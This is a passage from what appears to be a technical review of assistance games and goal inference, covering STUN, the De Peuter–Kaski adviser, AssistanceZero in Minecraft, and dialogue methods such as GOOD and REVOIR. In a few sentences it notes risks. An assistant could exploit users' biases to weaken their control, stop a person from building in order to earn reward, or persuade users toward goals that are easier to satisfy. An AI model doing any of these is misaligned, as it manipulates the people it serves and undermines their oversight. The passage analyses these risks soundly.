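and that only the weights B are unknown. In their version of the battle game StarCraft, one part of the reward is the remaining health of the team and the other is the damage it does to the enemy. A partner can therefore be cautious, aggressive or anything in between. STUN can also use a neural network to mix the parts in more complicated ways.

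Before the agents meet a real partner, the researchers draw many sets of weights and train a stand-in partner for each. They record how the stand-ins play and train a policy for the STUN agents that takes the weights as an input. When the agents meet an unknown partner, they compare its moves with the recordings. They judge a set of weights more probable if stand-ins with similar weights played like the partner. They then use their estimate of the weights as the policy's input, with no further training.

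STUN's agents pursue their partners' reward and are scored on it, so they are assistants in a sense that HSP's final agent is not. Zhang and colleagues paired them with eleven kinds of artificial partner in a battle of three units against five. STUN averaged 2.31 points of the partners' reward, compared with 2.07 for the best agents with one fixed style and 1.80 for the best agents that were trained on many rewards but did not infer the partner's. In another game, also played without people, the partners changed their behaviour every 20 epochs, or blocks of play, and STUN needed 5 to 10 epochs to adapt.

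Zhang and colleagues prove that agents learning from the inferred reward will reach the best policy if the estimate is correct on average. They support this condition with a result that holds as the amount of data grows without limit, which is little guide to how good the estimate will be early in a first meeting. STUN also relies on the recordings to learn how partners with each reward behave, so it may infer the wrong reward when a partner has a familiar reward but uses an unfamiliar convention.

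### Unknown goals and unknown biases

The assistant in De Peuter and Kaski's work has to separate a person's reward from their biases. In the day-trip task, a simulated traveller chooses from 100 sights on up to 20 topics. The unknown reward depends on which topics interest the traveller and how much they will pay for admission. About half of the travellers also have an *anchoring bias*, which means they won't consider any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. If a traveller turns down a museum, the assistant can't immediately tell whether the topic doesn't interest them or the museum is too far away.

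De Peuter and Kaski model the traveller's choice in two steps. The traveller first picks an action using the noisily rational rule, then uses the same rule to choose between that action and the suggestion. The second choice is easier, so its β is ten times as high, and the traveller seldom accepts a suggestion that seems clearly worse.

The assistant chooses its suggestions by *tree search*, which simulates many possible continuations and spends more time on the promising ones. It repeats these steps:

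1. Draw a possible person, with a particular reward and particular biases, from the current beliefs.
2. Try a suggestion and simulate that person's response, then continue a short way ahead.
3. Score the result with that person's reward.
4. Add the score to the running average for the suggestion.

In the day-trip task, the assistant runs 750,000 simulations and then makes the suggestion with the highest average. The search keeps separate averages for what follows each response, so it accounts for how an answer would change later advice. A suggestion can be worth making partly because interested and uninterested travellers would respond differently, and ATPO lacks this kind of deliberate investigation.

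The person makes every decision, and the experiments score the assistant on the person's true reward. In 75 simulated day trips, travellers with the adviser did significantly better from the 18th interaction onward than those with any rival method. A hybrid that could also change the plan directly was ahead from the 8th interaction, but the traveller could not stop it from making a bad change.

In the second task, a simulated manager decides how much of each of three products to make over 50 rounds. The manager's bias is to be too optimistic or too pessimistic about demand. De Peuter and Kaski ran this experiment 20 times.

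| Help for the manager | Average total reward |
|---|---|
| None | 123.7 |
| Watch first, infer the reward and bias, then take over | 165.6 |
| Advice and direct changes | 175.0 |
| Advice only | 185.5 |
| Take over with the true reward | 187.6 |

Advice closed about 97 percent of the gap between an unaided manager and an automatic planner that knew the true reward, but the manager had to decide in every round. When the manager could take part in only a few rounds, an automatic planner did better by relying on its starting assumptions.

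De Peuter and Kaski attribute the adviser's success in the day-trip task more to the person's ability to ignore bad advice than to better goal inference. They found only small differences in how accurately the methods inferred the reward. Inferring whether a person had the anchoring bias did help, since assistants that assumed everyone or no one had it did significantly worse after 11 interactions.

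The day-trip task also gives some evidence about what happens when the truth is not among the possibilities the assistant considers. The assistant tracked 1,024 combinations of reward and bias, too few to cover every reward a traveller might have. Late in the trips, all the methods had little uncertainty left but large errors in their estimates, like the assistant that is sure the person is building a cottage when they are building a bridge. The advice still worked because the travellers could reject it.

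De Peuter and Kaski simulated people who followed the same model of choice that the assistant used. They didn't test the assistant with a wrong model, although they think a perfect model of human behaviour is unlikely. They also warn that an assistant with a very accurate model could exploit people's biases to weaken their control.

### Who can the partner be?

Mirsky and colleagues say an ad hoc agent has to represent knowledge about potential teammates, such as how similar they are to past ones. The methods in this section build in that knowledge in different ways.

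| Method | Possible partners | Reward the agent pursues | Tests with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten voting agents | Agents trained for the same deliveries with different bonuses | Deliveries, plus bonuses in training | None |
| HSP | Players with fixed habits, generated from rewards for game events | Game reward, plus bonuses in training | 60 volunteers |
| ATPO | Teammates in a library of 2 to 32 models | Reward in the models it considers likely | None |
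| STUN | Agents whose rewards mix known parts | Partner's reward | None |
| Tree-search adviser | People with a reward and biases from chosen families | Person's reward | None |

The voting agents and HSP can do well with a partner outside their training set if the partner's behaviour is similar enough to behaviour they have trained with. Yu and colleagues made sure that their scripted partners differed from the training partners, and HSP still did well with most of them. HSP doesn't have to identify the partner's goal, so a wrong explanation of the partner's behaviour does no harm if the response is right.

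ATPO, STUN and the tree-search adviser act on their explanations of a partner's behavior, so it matters more whether the right explanation is among those they consider. ATPO can list several teammates for the same task, but someone has to describe each one in advance. STUN covers many more goals, but it learns how partners pursue each goal from its own stand-in partners. The adviser can attribute a rejected suggestion to a bias, but only one its designers included. It also assumes that people tend to choose what they value more, which rules out the person in Armstrong and Mindermann's example who always chooses the move with the lowest score.

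The simulated travellers never reject a suggestion in order to teach the assistant something. A real traveller might turn down a good museum to show that the whole day is too full, and the assistant would probably infer instead that the traveller dislikes the museum's topics or its price.

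## What did the Minecraft building assistant show?

Laidlaw and colleagues used their AssistanceZero method to train an assistant that helps people build Minecraft houses from blueprints that only the people can see. The researchers count about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals in this task and fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games. The sixteen people who tried the assistant rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained by imitation and 4.0 for an experienced human player.

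### Why researchers chose Minecraft

Minecraft's world is a coarse grid of blocks with simple physics, so a programmer can script most building jobs. In *Why Build an Assistant in Minecraft?*, Szlam, Gray and colleagues (2019) argued that this lets researchers focus on the harder problem of understanding what the player wants. In one of their examples, a player asks for a tower 15 blocks tall with a giant smiley on top, then interrupts with "wait, stop, make every other block red". The assistant has to realise that the player wants to change the tower, not stop building it. Minecraft also had about 91 million monthly players, and an assistant's mistakes there can be funny instead of harmful.

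The same group released a working bot, described in *CraftAssist* (Gray, Srinet and colleagues, 2019). The bot turns a chat message such as "go to the blue house" into a structured command, looks up the blue house in its memory and runs a script. It has no reward function, and the players decide whether it was useful. The project's most important contribution to later work on assistance games was a collection of 2,586 houses. One player built each house, with a 30-minute limit and no instructions except to build a house.

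Another project from 2019 split the job between two people. An architect sees the target structure but can't touch the blocks, and a builder places the blocks but can't see the target. They communicate only by chat. The researchers recorded 509 of these games, with 15,926 messages in total.

Telling the builder the goal in words did not remove the coordination problem. *MDC-R* (Madge, Camilleri and colleagues, 2025) describes an architect who sent the builder to the right of a yellow triangle. The builder asked whose right that was, and the architect apologised and changed the instruction to the builder's left. Another architect called a whole pillar "the green block", and the builder had to ask for clarification. Players also settled on conventions as they went, such as "the 7" for a shape that looked like one.

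The builder's job was also hard for computers. In *BAP v2*, Jayannavar, Ren and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict which blocks the human builder would place or remove after each instruction. Their best model scored 53.0 out of 100 on F1, which penalises both wrong and missed moves. The main difficulty was spatial reasoning.

Laidlaw and colleagues took the houses from the first project and removed the chat. Their assistant has to infer the blueprint from what the person builds.

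### The rules of the building game

The *Minecraft Building Assistance Game* takes place on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions. Each position holds one of ten block types, including air. On each turn, a player can do nothing, move one step, place a block or break one. Because placing and breaking require a choice of position, there are more than 20,000 possible actions, but only a small share are valid at any moment. Both players have unlimited blocks, which makes helping harder because the assistant can't be useful just by fetching materials.

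The goal θ is a complete grid of blocks. The *edit distance* d(s, θ) is the smallest number of blocks that the players would have to place or break to turn the current state s into the goal. The reward for a turn is the fall in this distance:

R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ),

where s′ is the state after both players have acted. A correct block shortens the distance by one and earns the pair a point, and a mistake costs them one. The formula printed in the paper has the two distances the other way round, which would reward mistakes, but the paper's text gives +1 for a correct action.

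The figure of 10⁴⁰⁰ counts possible arrangements of blocks, and almost none of them look like houses. All the goals in the experiments came from the 2,586 recorded houses. The researchers shrank houses that were up to twice the permitted size, and used different houses for training and testing. The assistant could learn what houses tend to look like, but it had never seen the ones in the tests.

Minecraft is slow, so the researchers wrote a simulator that runs about 100 times as fast. The simulator can also connect to the real game, where people can play with the trained assistants.

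### Why a standard method built almost nothing

With a fixed human model, the game becomes an assistance POMDP, which many reinforcement learning algorithms can in principle handle. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), which adjusts a policy in small steps toward actions that have earned more reward. PPO is *model-free*, so it doesn't learn to predict what will happen next. A PPO agent that could see the blueprint completed 79 percent of a house in three minutes. But a PPO assistant that could remember earlier turns and couldn't see the blueprint contributed nothing.

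Early in training, an assistant places blocks more or less at random. If one block in 20 is right, each block earns 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.9 points on average, while doing nothing earns zero. The rewards therefore favor doing nothing, and PPO learned to stop building.

The shared reward also makes it hard to tell which actions helped. If the person places a correct block while the assistant walks into a corner, the assistant still receives a point. The assistant can lose a point when a sensible guess about the blueprint turns out wrong by bad luck. Over a game of up to 1,500 turns, this noise hides most of the assistant's own effect.

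The researchers then rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks and gave it extra training in choosing the right type of block. With these changes and no memory, the best PPO assistant built 7.2 percent of the house. The researchers warn that rewarding only the assistant's own blocks changes the game and could be dangerous, since the assistant might earn more reward by stopping the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

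Training the same PPO assistant to also predict the blueprint reduced its share to 2.8 percent. Goal inference alone was not enough because PPO had no step for using the prediction to choose its actions.

### How AssistanceZero works

AssistanceZero builds on AlphaZero, an algorithm that became superhuman at chess and Go. AlphaZero chooses its moves using *Monte Carlo tree search*. This search requires information about what each move leads to and how the game is scored, but the building assistant isn't given what the person will do next or which blocks will score.

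AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to fill in the missing information. The network takes the history of the game so far and has four outputs, called *heads*:

- The policy head gives the probability of each action that the assistant might take.
- The value head estimates the total reward still to come.
- The goal head gives the probability of each block type at each position in the finished house.
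- The human-action head gives the probability of each action that the person might take next.

The goal head avoids listing 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses by giving ten probabilities for each of 1,100 positions, or 11,000 numbers in total. It treats each position separately. If the person is equally likely to want a cottage or a tower, the head can give each block of either building a 50 percent chance, but it can't directly represent that the cottage's blocks all go together. The network makes new predictions after each move, however, so one long row of blocks can raise the probability of every cottage block at once.

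Before each move, the search repeats these steps:

1. Choose an action for the assistant.
2. Draw an action for the person from the human-action head.
3. Work out the new state from the rules of the game, and estimate the reward from the goal head.
4. Continue until the search reaches a situation it has not visited before, then use the value head to estimate the rest.
5. Update the average result of every assistant action along the way.

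In the first step, the search picks the action a with the highest value of

Q(h, a) + c · π(a | h) · √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a)).

Here h is the history, a is the action, Q is the action's average result so far, and π is the probability the policy head gives it. N(h) is the number of choices made at this point in the search, and N(h, a) is the number of times the search chose this action. The second term is large for actions that have a high π but that the search has rarely tried, and c sets the term's weight. During training, the search runs 100 simulations per move. The assistant then picks an action with a probability proportional to N(h, a)^1.5, so an action tried 40 times is eight times as likely to be picked as one tried 10 times.

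Suppose the goal head gives a 70 percent chance that a position should hold a plank and a 30 percent chance that it should be empty. Placing a plank there has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the chance of a plank were 40 percent, the expected reward would be −0.2, so the assistant would do better to leave the position empty for now.

The search can use different predictions about the blueprint to estimate each player's reward. For the person's simulated move, it uses the predictions made after that move, because the move is evidence about the blueprint. For the assistant's move, it uses the earlier predictions, because the assistant learns nothing about the blueprint from its own choice of block.

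### Training the four heads

The assistant plays many games with a simulated person, and the training program then adjusts the network to reduce a weighted sum of five errors.

| Head | What it should match | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The action probabilities that the search produced | 1 |
| Value | The total reward that followed | 0.01 |
| Goal | The true blueprint | 3 |
| Goal | The predictions made when the game was played | Rises from 0 to 30 |
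| Human action | What the simulated person did | 1 |

The second error term for the goal head stops it from fitting the most recent houses too closely. In a smaller test, the assistant built 25.2 percent of the house with this term and 18.1 percent without it.

The network is trained on many histories paired with the true blueprints, and training penalises it for giving the right blocks a low probability. It doesn't apply Bayes' rule explicitly, but its penalty is lowest when its probabilities match those Bayes' rule would give for the training houses and the simulated person. Its goal inference therefore depends on the human model as much as the explicit calculation does, but the dependence is hidden in the network's weights.

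Laidlaw and colleagues tested each assistant in 1,000 games with a simulated person trained by imitation. The table counts only the blocks this simulated person placed or broke, not steps.

| Assistant | House completed | Simulated person's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best PPO version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
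| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, search off during the test | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

With AssistanceZero, the simulated person placed or broke 42 fewer blocks and the pair finished more of the house. The search helped during training by giving the policy head better moves to copy, and turning it off during the test made no difference. Without memory, the assistant's share in the smaller test fell from 25.2 percent to slightly below zero.

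### Choosing a simulated person

Those results all depend on one simulated person who, working alone, finished only about 70 percent of a house. The researchers then compared eight models of human players to find a better stand-in for real ones.

Two of the models learned to build by maximising the reward, one with PPO and the other with AlphaZero. The PPO model included some randomness, which made it roughly Boltzmann-rational. The other six models used recordings of five people, who played 18 games in total. They built alone in half the games, and in the other half an experienced Minecraft player helped without seeing the blueprint. The two players could watch each other but couldn't talk.

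Three models imitated these recordings through *behaviour cloning*, which trains a network to predict the person's next action. One learned from only the games played alone, one from only the games with help, and one from all 18. The last three models used a method called piKL to combine each imitator with tree search. The imitator predicts likely human moves, and the search favours those that make progress on the house.

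The table compares four of the models with real people building alone. The imitator and the piKL model shown here used all 18 games.

| Human model | Prediction error | House built after 3 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 79% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 9% | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation with search (piKL) | 1.98 | 26% | 75% | 91% |
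| Real people | – | 25% | 80% | 95% |

The prediction error is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model assigned to what the person did. With natural logarithms, an error of 1.98 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14 percent, and 12.23 to about 1 in 200,000. The models that maximised reward built much faster than people but predicted people's actions very badly.

The imitator was the best predictor, but it built too slowly. Its small errors add up because each one leads to a situation a little less like the recordings. Search corrects this by steering the model back toward useful moves. The researchers chose an amount of search that kept the model close to human speed. In three minutes, the model finished 39 percent of the house at a setting that gave search more influence and 21 percent at one that gave search less.

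When piKL plans, it assumes that the other player will do nothing, so it is close to the solitary human in Lazarski and Fisac's hierarchy. The imitation model it starts from may still have learned some habits from people who knew they had help, but the search gives the simulated person no reason to teach.

### Testing assistants with other human models

The researchers trained one assistant with each of the eight human models. They then ran what was effectively a cross-play test with a hidden goal, pairing every assistant with each of the eight models for 100 games.

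In most pairings, the assistant reduced the number of actions the simulated person needed without reducing how much of the house the pair finished. Assistants trained with piKL models did best overall. Assistants trained with the PPO and AlphaZero models did worst, probably because they had practised only with fast and nearly flawless builders, much like the self-play agents in Overcooked.

The plain imitator predicted people slightly better than piKL did, but the piKL assistants worked better with other partners. Milli and Dragan had already shown that a more accurate human model does not always lead to better goal inference. Here the likely reason is that predicting one move at a time does not capture the fact that people eventually finish the house.

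This test was easier than helping strangers, because six of the eight models came from recordings of the same five people, and each piKL model contained one of the imitators. The researchers also used these results to choose the assistant for their remaining experiments. They chose the one trained with the piKL model based on all 18 games. For both reasons, that assistant's tests with new people are better evidence.

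### Comparison with imitation

Most AI assistants begin with *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict a large amount of human-made text or code. *Supervised fine-tuning* then trains the model to imitate examples of good assistance. Laidlaw and colleagues built a Minecraft version of each stage.

For pretraining, they had the imitator build 10,000 houses alone, deleted the blueprints from the records and trained a network to predict the imitator's next action. The resulting assistant works like autocomplete, acting mostly when it can predict the person's next action with high confidence. For fine-tuning, they trained this network further on the recorded moves of the experienced player who had helped in half of the 18 games. They tried 540 combinations of training settings and kept the best.

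| Assistant | House completed | Simulated person's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The simulated person here was the chosen piKL model. AssistanceZero saved it 66 actions, more than a quarter of the total, while the other two assistants saved four or five.

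Szlam and colleagues had predicted both problems in 2019. They wrote that recordings of ordinary play are a poor guide for an assistant, because an assistant should act differently from a player. They also noted that using people as assistants is hard to scale. The fine-tuned assistant learned from nine games of expert help, while AssistanceZero practised for about 8.2 million simulated turns and received a score after each one.

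The comparison therefore shows how much a simulator and a known reward can help when recordings of good assistance are scarce. It did not test an imitator trained on thousands of games of expert help, which would be closer to how companies fine-tune language models.

### Sixteen people and their houses

In the human study, each of the 16 participants received a different house from the test set, shown as a transparent blueprint over the game. Each participant built the house alone for practice, then built it four more times, once alone and once each with AssistanceZero, the fine-tuned assistant and an experienced human player. None of the assistants had seen the house before.

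People get faster when they build the same house repeatedly, so the researchers varied the order of the four conditions to balance out the effect of practice. They didn't tell participants anything about the assistants, or even whether the three were different.

| Assistant | Average helpfulness out of 5 | 90 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 1.7 | 1.4 to 2.0 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | 2.7 to 3.5 |
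| Experienced human | 4.0 | 3.5 to 4.5 |

Participants also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone. The paper says in one place that AssistanceZero is nearly as helpful as the human assistant, and in another that a "sizeable gap" remains. The ratings fit the second description better, since AssistanceZero's rating was only a little over halfway from the fine-tuned assistant's to the human's.

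People were most impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. In one video from Laidlaw and colleagues, the assistant has built the stone walls one block too high. The person breaks one of the extra blocks, and the assistant helps break the rest. One missing block changes what the network predicts for the whole top row, presumably because most of the houses it trained on have level walls.

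The researchers describe the assistant as understanding pragmatic communication, but this example doesn't require that understanding. Someone building alone would also break a misplaced block, so an assistant that assumes the person is building alone can make the same inference. In Lazarski and Fisac's small block game, the person couldn't correct such an assistant because the game ended when the robot placed the last block. In Minecraft, the person can undo a mistake and the assistant has time to respond.

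### Limits of the experiments

The building game is a much harder test of handling unknown goals than of handling unknown conventions. The assistant had not met the 16 participants before, and its human model came from only five other people, so the study does test zero-shot assistance. But people need no private code to show that they want a wall, since they can start building it, and each correct block is also evidence of their goal. The participants may have differed in speed, skill and the order in which they built, but the game gave them little reason to use signals that a stranger could read in opposite ways, like the light in Cat and Dog.

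Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare AssistanceZero with a complete version of RLHF. They explain that RLHF usually has people compare single responses, but more than half of an assistant's actions in Minecraft are movements, and it's hard to say whether a step to the left is more helpful than a step up. Raters could instead compare longer stretches of play, as they did in the 2017 work on Atari games. No such comparison was made, so the results show an advantage over imitation but not over human feedback. The experiments also didn't test the researchers' claim that assistance games remove a reason to deceive.

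Training also needs the true blueprint to compute the reward and to correct the goal head. This is possible because 2,586 people had already built houses that could serve as goals, and a computer can check a house block by block. Few other tasks come with a large collection of exact goals, although the researchers suggest using written task descriptions for language models.

Some goals become clear once the work is finished. For example, a finished house is good evidence of what its builder wanted. Gensyn's *Introducing BlockAssist* describes an open-source Minecraft assistant that follows the AssistanceZero set-up and uses the recording of each completed session to train an updated version. The announcement includes no measurements of how much the assistant improves.

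Finally, the reward depends only on blocks, so saving the person an action always counts as a gain, which is wrong for someone who wants to learn to build. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, argue that coaching doesn't fit an assistance game, because the learner wants to do well now while the coach wants the learner to do well alone later. They trained a coach that sometimes holds back help and tested it with 33 people learning to fly a simulated racing drone. After 40 minutes of practice, lap times had fallen by 27.9 percent on average with this coach, compared with 11.3 and 6.2 percent with two other coaches.

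## Does goal inference work when goals are expressed in language?

A goal expressed in language, such as "plan a dinner that everyone can eat", is harder to infer than a Minecraft blueprint. Designers can't list every goal that people might put into words, and people revise their goals as they talk. But an assistant that converses with people can ask them about their goals, which the Minecraft assistant could not do.

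### Goals that change during the conversation

Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, adapted the definition of an assistance game to this situation. In the standard game, the person has one fixed goal θ from a known set. In an *open-universe assistance game*, the person has a set of goals at each time t,

{θ¹ₜ, θ²ₜ, …},

and both the number of goals and their content can change. The transition rule now covers changes in the goals as well as in the world, and the reward is the number of current goals that the state satisfies.

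For example, a shopper might begin with "buy cake ingredients", settle on a vanilla cake for 12, and add "no dairy" after the assistant asks a question. Once the right items are in the cart, the assistant crosses those goals off.

The new definition creates a problem that doesn't arise when goals are fixed. If the assistant's words can change the person's goals, and the reward depends on the person's current goals, the assistant can get more reward by persuading the person to adopt goals that are easier to satisfy.

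Exact inference over every possible sentence is out of reach, so Ma and colleagues' method, GOOD, has language models do the work. After each round of conversation, a model proposes new sets of goals, including some that the person has only implied, and removes those that no longer fit. It then ranks the rest. In one version, the model simply picks the most likely set. In the other, it compares the sets two at a time. The winner gets two win points and the loser two loss points. If both seem equally likely, each gets one win point, and if both seem equally unlikely, each gets one loss point. A set with α win points and β loss points scores

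α / (α + β).

Three wins and one loss give a score of 6 / (6 + 2) = 0.75. GOOD acts on sets whose score is high and reasonably certain, and it can ask about the others. The score is a win rate, not the probability that the person has those goals, so several similar sets can all score 0.75.

Recognising the right goal was much easier than coming up with it. In a test with 30 multiple-choice questions, each with 20 candidates, comparing pairs picked a correct candidate every time, while asking a model directly succeeded 56 to 63 percent of the time. When a language model had to write the candidates itself, the success rate of comparing pairs fell to 33 percent, slightly below the 37 percent of a model that just answered the question.

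Ma and colleagues also tested the whole method on grocery shopping, household robotics and coding. In each domain, at least one version of GOOD matched or outperformed assistants that worked from the full conversation or a summary of it. Language models played the users and graded the results. In a small check, human graders ranked the methods in much the same order.

Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, compared GOOD with their own method, BALI, which also uses the person's actions and looks a few steps ahead before the robot moves. In 967 simulated cooking sessions, GOOD identified the recipe correctly at 57 percent of steps, and the robot took 13.4 unnecessary steps per session. BALI without questions was right equally often but took 4.9 unnecessary steps, so its advantage probably came more from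 planning than from better guesses about the recipe. When BALI could ask questions, it asked about two per session, its accuracy rose to 75 to 79 percent, and the unnecessary steps fell to 3.1 to 4.1.

Three members of the research group who had not worked on the project also cooked with a real robot, using mock ingredients. One asked for "something quick" and started a smoothie, and the robot began blending when it should have kept fetching ingredients. The robot needed 12 to 14 seconds to choose each step.

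### What is a question worth?

BALI asks a question when it is uncertain enough about the goal to justify interrupting. But some uncertainty doesn't affect what the assistant should do. If it doesn't know whether a shopper avoids milk because of the taste or for ethical reasons, it can buy oat milk without asking.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, estimate how much an answer would improve what the assistant does next. Their method, REVOIR, appeared in September 2026. It treats a conversation as an assistance game in which the reward is the value of the finished task minus the costs to the user, such as reading questions and writing answers. It guides an existing language model and needs no extra training. At each turn, REVOIR does the following:

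1. It proposes a handful of possible intentions and scores how well each fits the conversation. The scores, scaled to add up to 1, become its belief.
2. It estimates the reward for acting now. If the user can reply with a correction, it adds what it expects to earn after the correction, minus the cost of making one.
3. It drafts several questions and simulates the user's answer under each intention. For each question, it estimates how much it would earn by acting on the answer, then subtracts the cost of asking and answering.
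4. It asks the best question if that has a higher value than acting. Otherwise, it acts.

Suppose someone asks for "a small house by the lake", and the assistant gives the cottage a probability of 0.7 and the tower 0.3. The right building earns 1 point and the wrong one earns nothing. Asking a question and getting the answer deducts 0.1 points in total and always reveals which building the person wants, so asking first earns 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 points.

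| Situation | Value of building the cottage now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| The first attempt is final | 0.7 | Ask |
| The person can correct a mistake for 0.1 points | 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97 | Build |
| A mistake also wastes work worth 0.5 points | 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.82 | Ask |

The assistant is equally uncertain in all three rows. A rule that looked only at uncertainty would make the same choice each time.

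REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can miss two questions that would be useful together but not separately. It also uses a language model to propose the intentions, simulate the answers and evaluate the results. If the proposed intentions leave out the tower, no simulated answer will mention it.

### Fewer questions and better results

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on a household-planning benchmark with more than 230 objects. The assistant has to complete tasks such as making an omelette for a simulated user whose preferences are hidden. The user might prefer non-dairy milk, for example, or want drinks served first.

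| Assistant | Share of preferences met |
|---|---|
| Language model fine-tuned to ask questions | 44% |
| REVOIR without example users | 50–52% |
| REVOIR with example users in its instructions | 56–59% |

With the examples, REVOIR asked about a fifth as many questions as the fine-tuned model. It met 59 percent of preferences for users who were among the examples and 56 percent for new users. It also scored about 6 percentage points higher than an assistant that always asked. These are clear gains, but the best version still missed more than 40 percent of users' preferences.

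A second test used ambiguous factual questions. When the assistant's first answer was final, REVOIR with a small language model and its largest word budget asked users 5.6 questions on average. When users could correct the answer, it asked 2.6 questions and received 1.3 corrections, with about the same accuracy. The other methods asked more questions when corrections were possible.

Ordinary reasoning models did not weigh questions this way. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested agents that reason in text before each step, using several levels of reasoning effort. Above the low setting, GPT-5.4 mini asked very few questions, and its answers did not improve consistently. The researchers think the model used the extra reasoning to try to improve its answer instead of checking whether the request was clear.

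Reasoning does not always make models ask fewer questions, though. In *One More Turn, Less Regret*, Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) scored models on whether they found the user's hidden intention, and deducted points for long conversations and useless questions. With reasoning switched on, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged fewer rounds of questions (1.15 instead of 1.39), while Qwen 3.5 Flash averaged more (1.07 instead of 0.96). Both scored higher. DeepSeek V4 Flash used fewer rounds and scored slightly lower. GPT-4.1, which has no reasoning mode, practically tied with the top scorer, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

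An assistant can also cover several possibilities in one answer instead of asking or guessing. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed the actors from four versions. With answers like this, the model scored higher than every method that asked questions, partly because the test didn't penalize length.

### Learning when to ask

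A list is handy on a large screen and annoying when someone is driving. In December 2025, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained an assistant to choose between guessing, listing several answers and asking. One of their examples is a question about how many national basketball championships Louisville has, which could mean the men's or the women's team. The assistant's reward is

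accuracy − α × (number of questions) − β × (words in the final answer),

with accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100. The assistant sees α and β at the start. If a question would raise its expected accuracy by 10 points, it should ask when α is 2 but not when α is 20.

During training, one language model plays a user who knows the intended meaning, and another plays the assistant. They have many conversations about each question. The training program finds the sequence of moves with the highest average reward across all the meanings, then trains the assistant on the best conversations that follow it. It averages across meanings because guessing "men's" would look like an excellent strategy if judged only on conversations where the user meant the men's team.

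The trained assistant, a fairly small model, learned to respond to the deductions. On general-knowledge questions, it asked for clarification in 55 percent of conversations when asking carried no deduction and in 18 percent when α was 20. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was given the deductions only as instructions, instead asked more often, going from 24 to 50 percent. Gemini 3 Flash went from 34 to 22 percent. Both Gemini models were more accurate than the trained assistant on ambiguous questions, but they scored lower after the deductions.

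Berant and colleagues call this collaborative self-play, but only the assistant learns. The simulated user stays fixed, and only it has access to the meaning that determines the reward, so the assistant's task amounts to a small assistance POMDP. Both players began as the same language model, which could have made them unusually good at understanding each other. Berant and colleagues got similar results when a different model played the user, although it came from the same family.

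### Helping without a conversation

A person busy setting the table may not want to answer questions. *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, June 2026) presents a way to train language models to infer goals from actions alone. The model watches someone in a simulated home and lists several possible goals with a probability for each, and a helper then fetches what the person is likely to need.

AssistanceZero needed the true blueprint during training. MindZero needs no record of the true goals, because its reward depends on how well the proposed goals explain what the person did:

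Σᵢ qᵢ [log P(actions | goalᵢ) + log P(goalᵢ)] − Σᵢ qᵢ log qᵢ.

Here qᵢ is the probability the model gives to goal i. The first term in the brackets is high if the goal makes the observed actions likely, and the second is high if the goal is plausible in itself. Without the second term, the model could propose a goal that involves every object in the house, which would explain almost anything the person picked up. The last part of the formula rewards the model for spreading probability over several goals. A planning program or another language model has to estimate P(actions | goal), so MindZero still depends on a model of how people act.

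If the helper commits to a wrong goal early, it wastes time and may have to undo its work. In the household test, the full method made the simulated person 19.1 percent faster. The gain fell to 10.3 percent when the model could propose only one goal at a time, and to 5.2 percent without the reward for keeping possibilities open.

Changing the inferred goal constantly can be just as bad. In a simpler grid game, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash changed their inferences so often that their helpers kept turning around and didn't pick up a block before the game ended. These helpers gave no speed-up, while those using the MindZero models gave 23 to 25 percent.

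Zhang and colleagues then had 12 people from their university do four of the simulated household tasks. A small model trained with MindZero made them 19.7 percent faster, compared with 2.6 percent for the same model before training. Gemini 3 Flash, a much larger model, made them 23.4 percent faster, which was not significantly different from the result with MindZero. The method therefore worked with people it had not trained with, although the uncertainty was large. As in the Minecraft study, people had little use for private signals in these tasks.

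### Training language models in assistance games

Laidlaw and colleagues end their Minecraft paper by proposing a way to train chat assistants. The actions would be messages, the state would be the conversation so far, and the hidden goals would come from a large collection of written task descriptions. One language model, perhaps trained further on real chats, would receive a description and play the person. Another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. Because the reward would come only then, the assistant could benefit from asking a question even if it made its first reply less impressive.

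Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, built something close to this, although they don't describe it as an assistance game. They took about 130,000 real conversations with ChatGPT and used another model to summarise what each user was trying to do. They trained simulators to write the user's next message from the summary and the conversation so far. They then trained a small assistant on 100,000 tasks, with one of these simulators as the user.

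Training raised the share of requirements the assistant met in a set of demanding user requests from 28.8 to 41.4 percent. But an assistant that practised with an ordinary language model playing the user reached 40.5 percent, so most of the gain came from the practice itself. The test graded only one response to each request, so it is weak evidence of how an assistant handles a long conversation.

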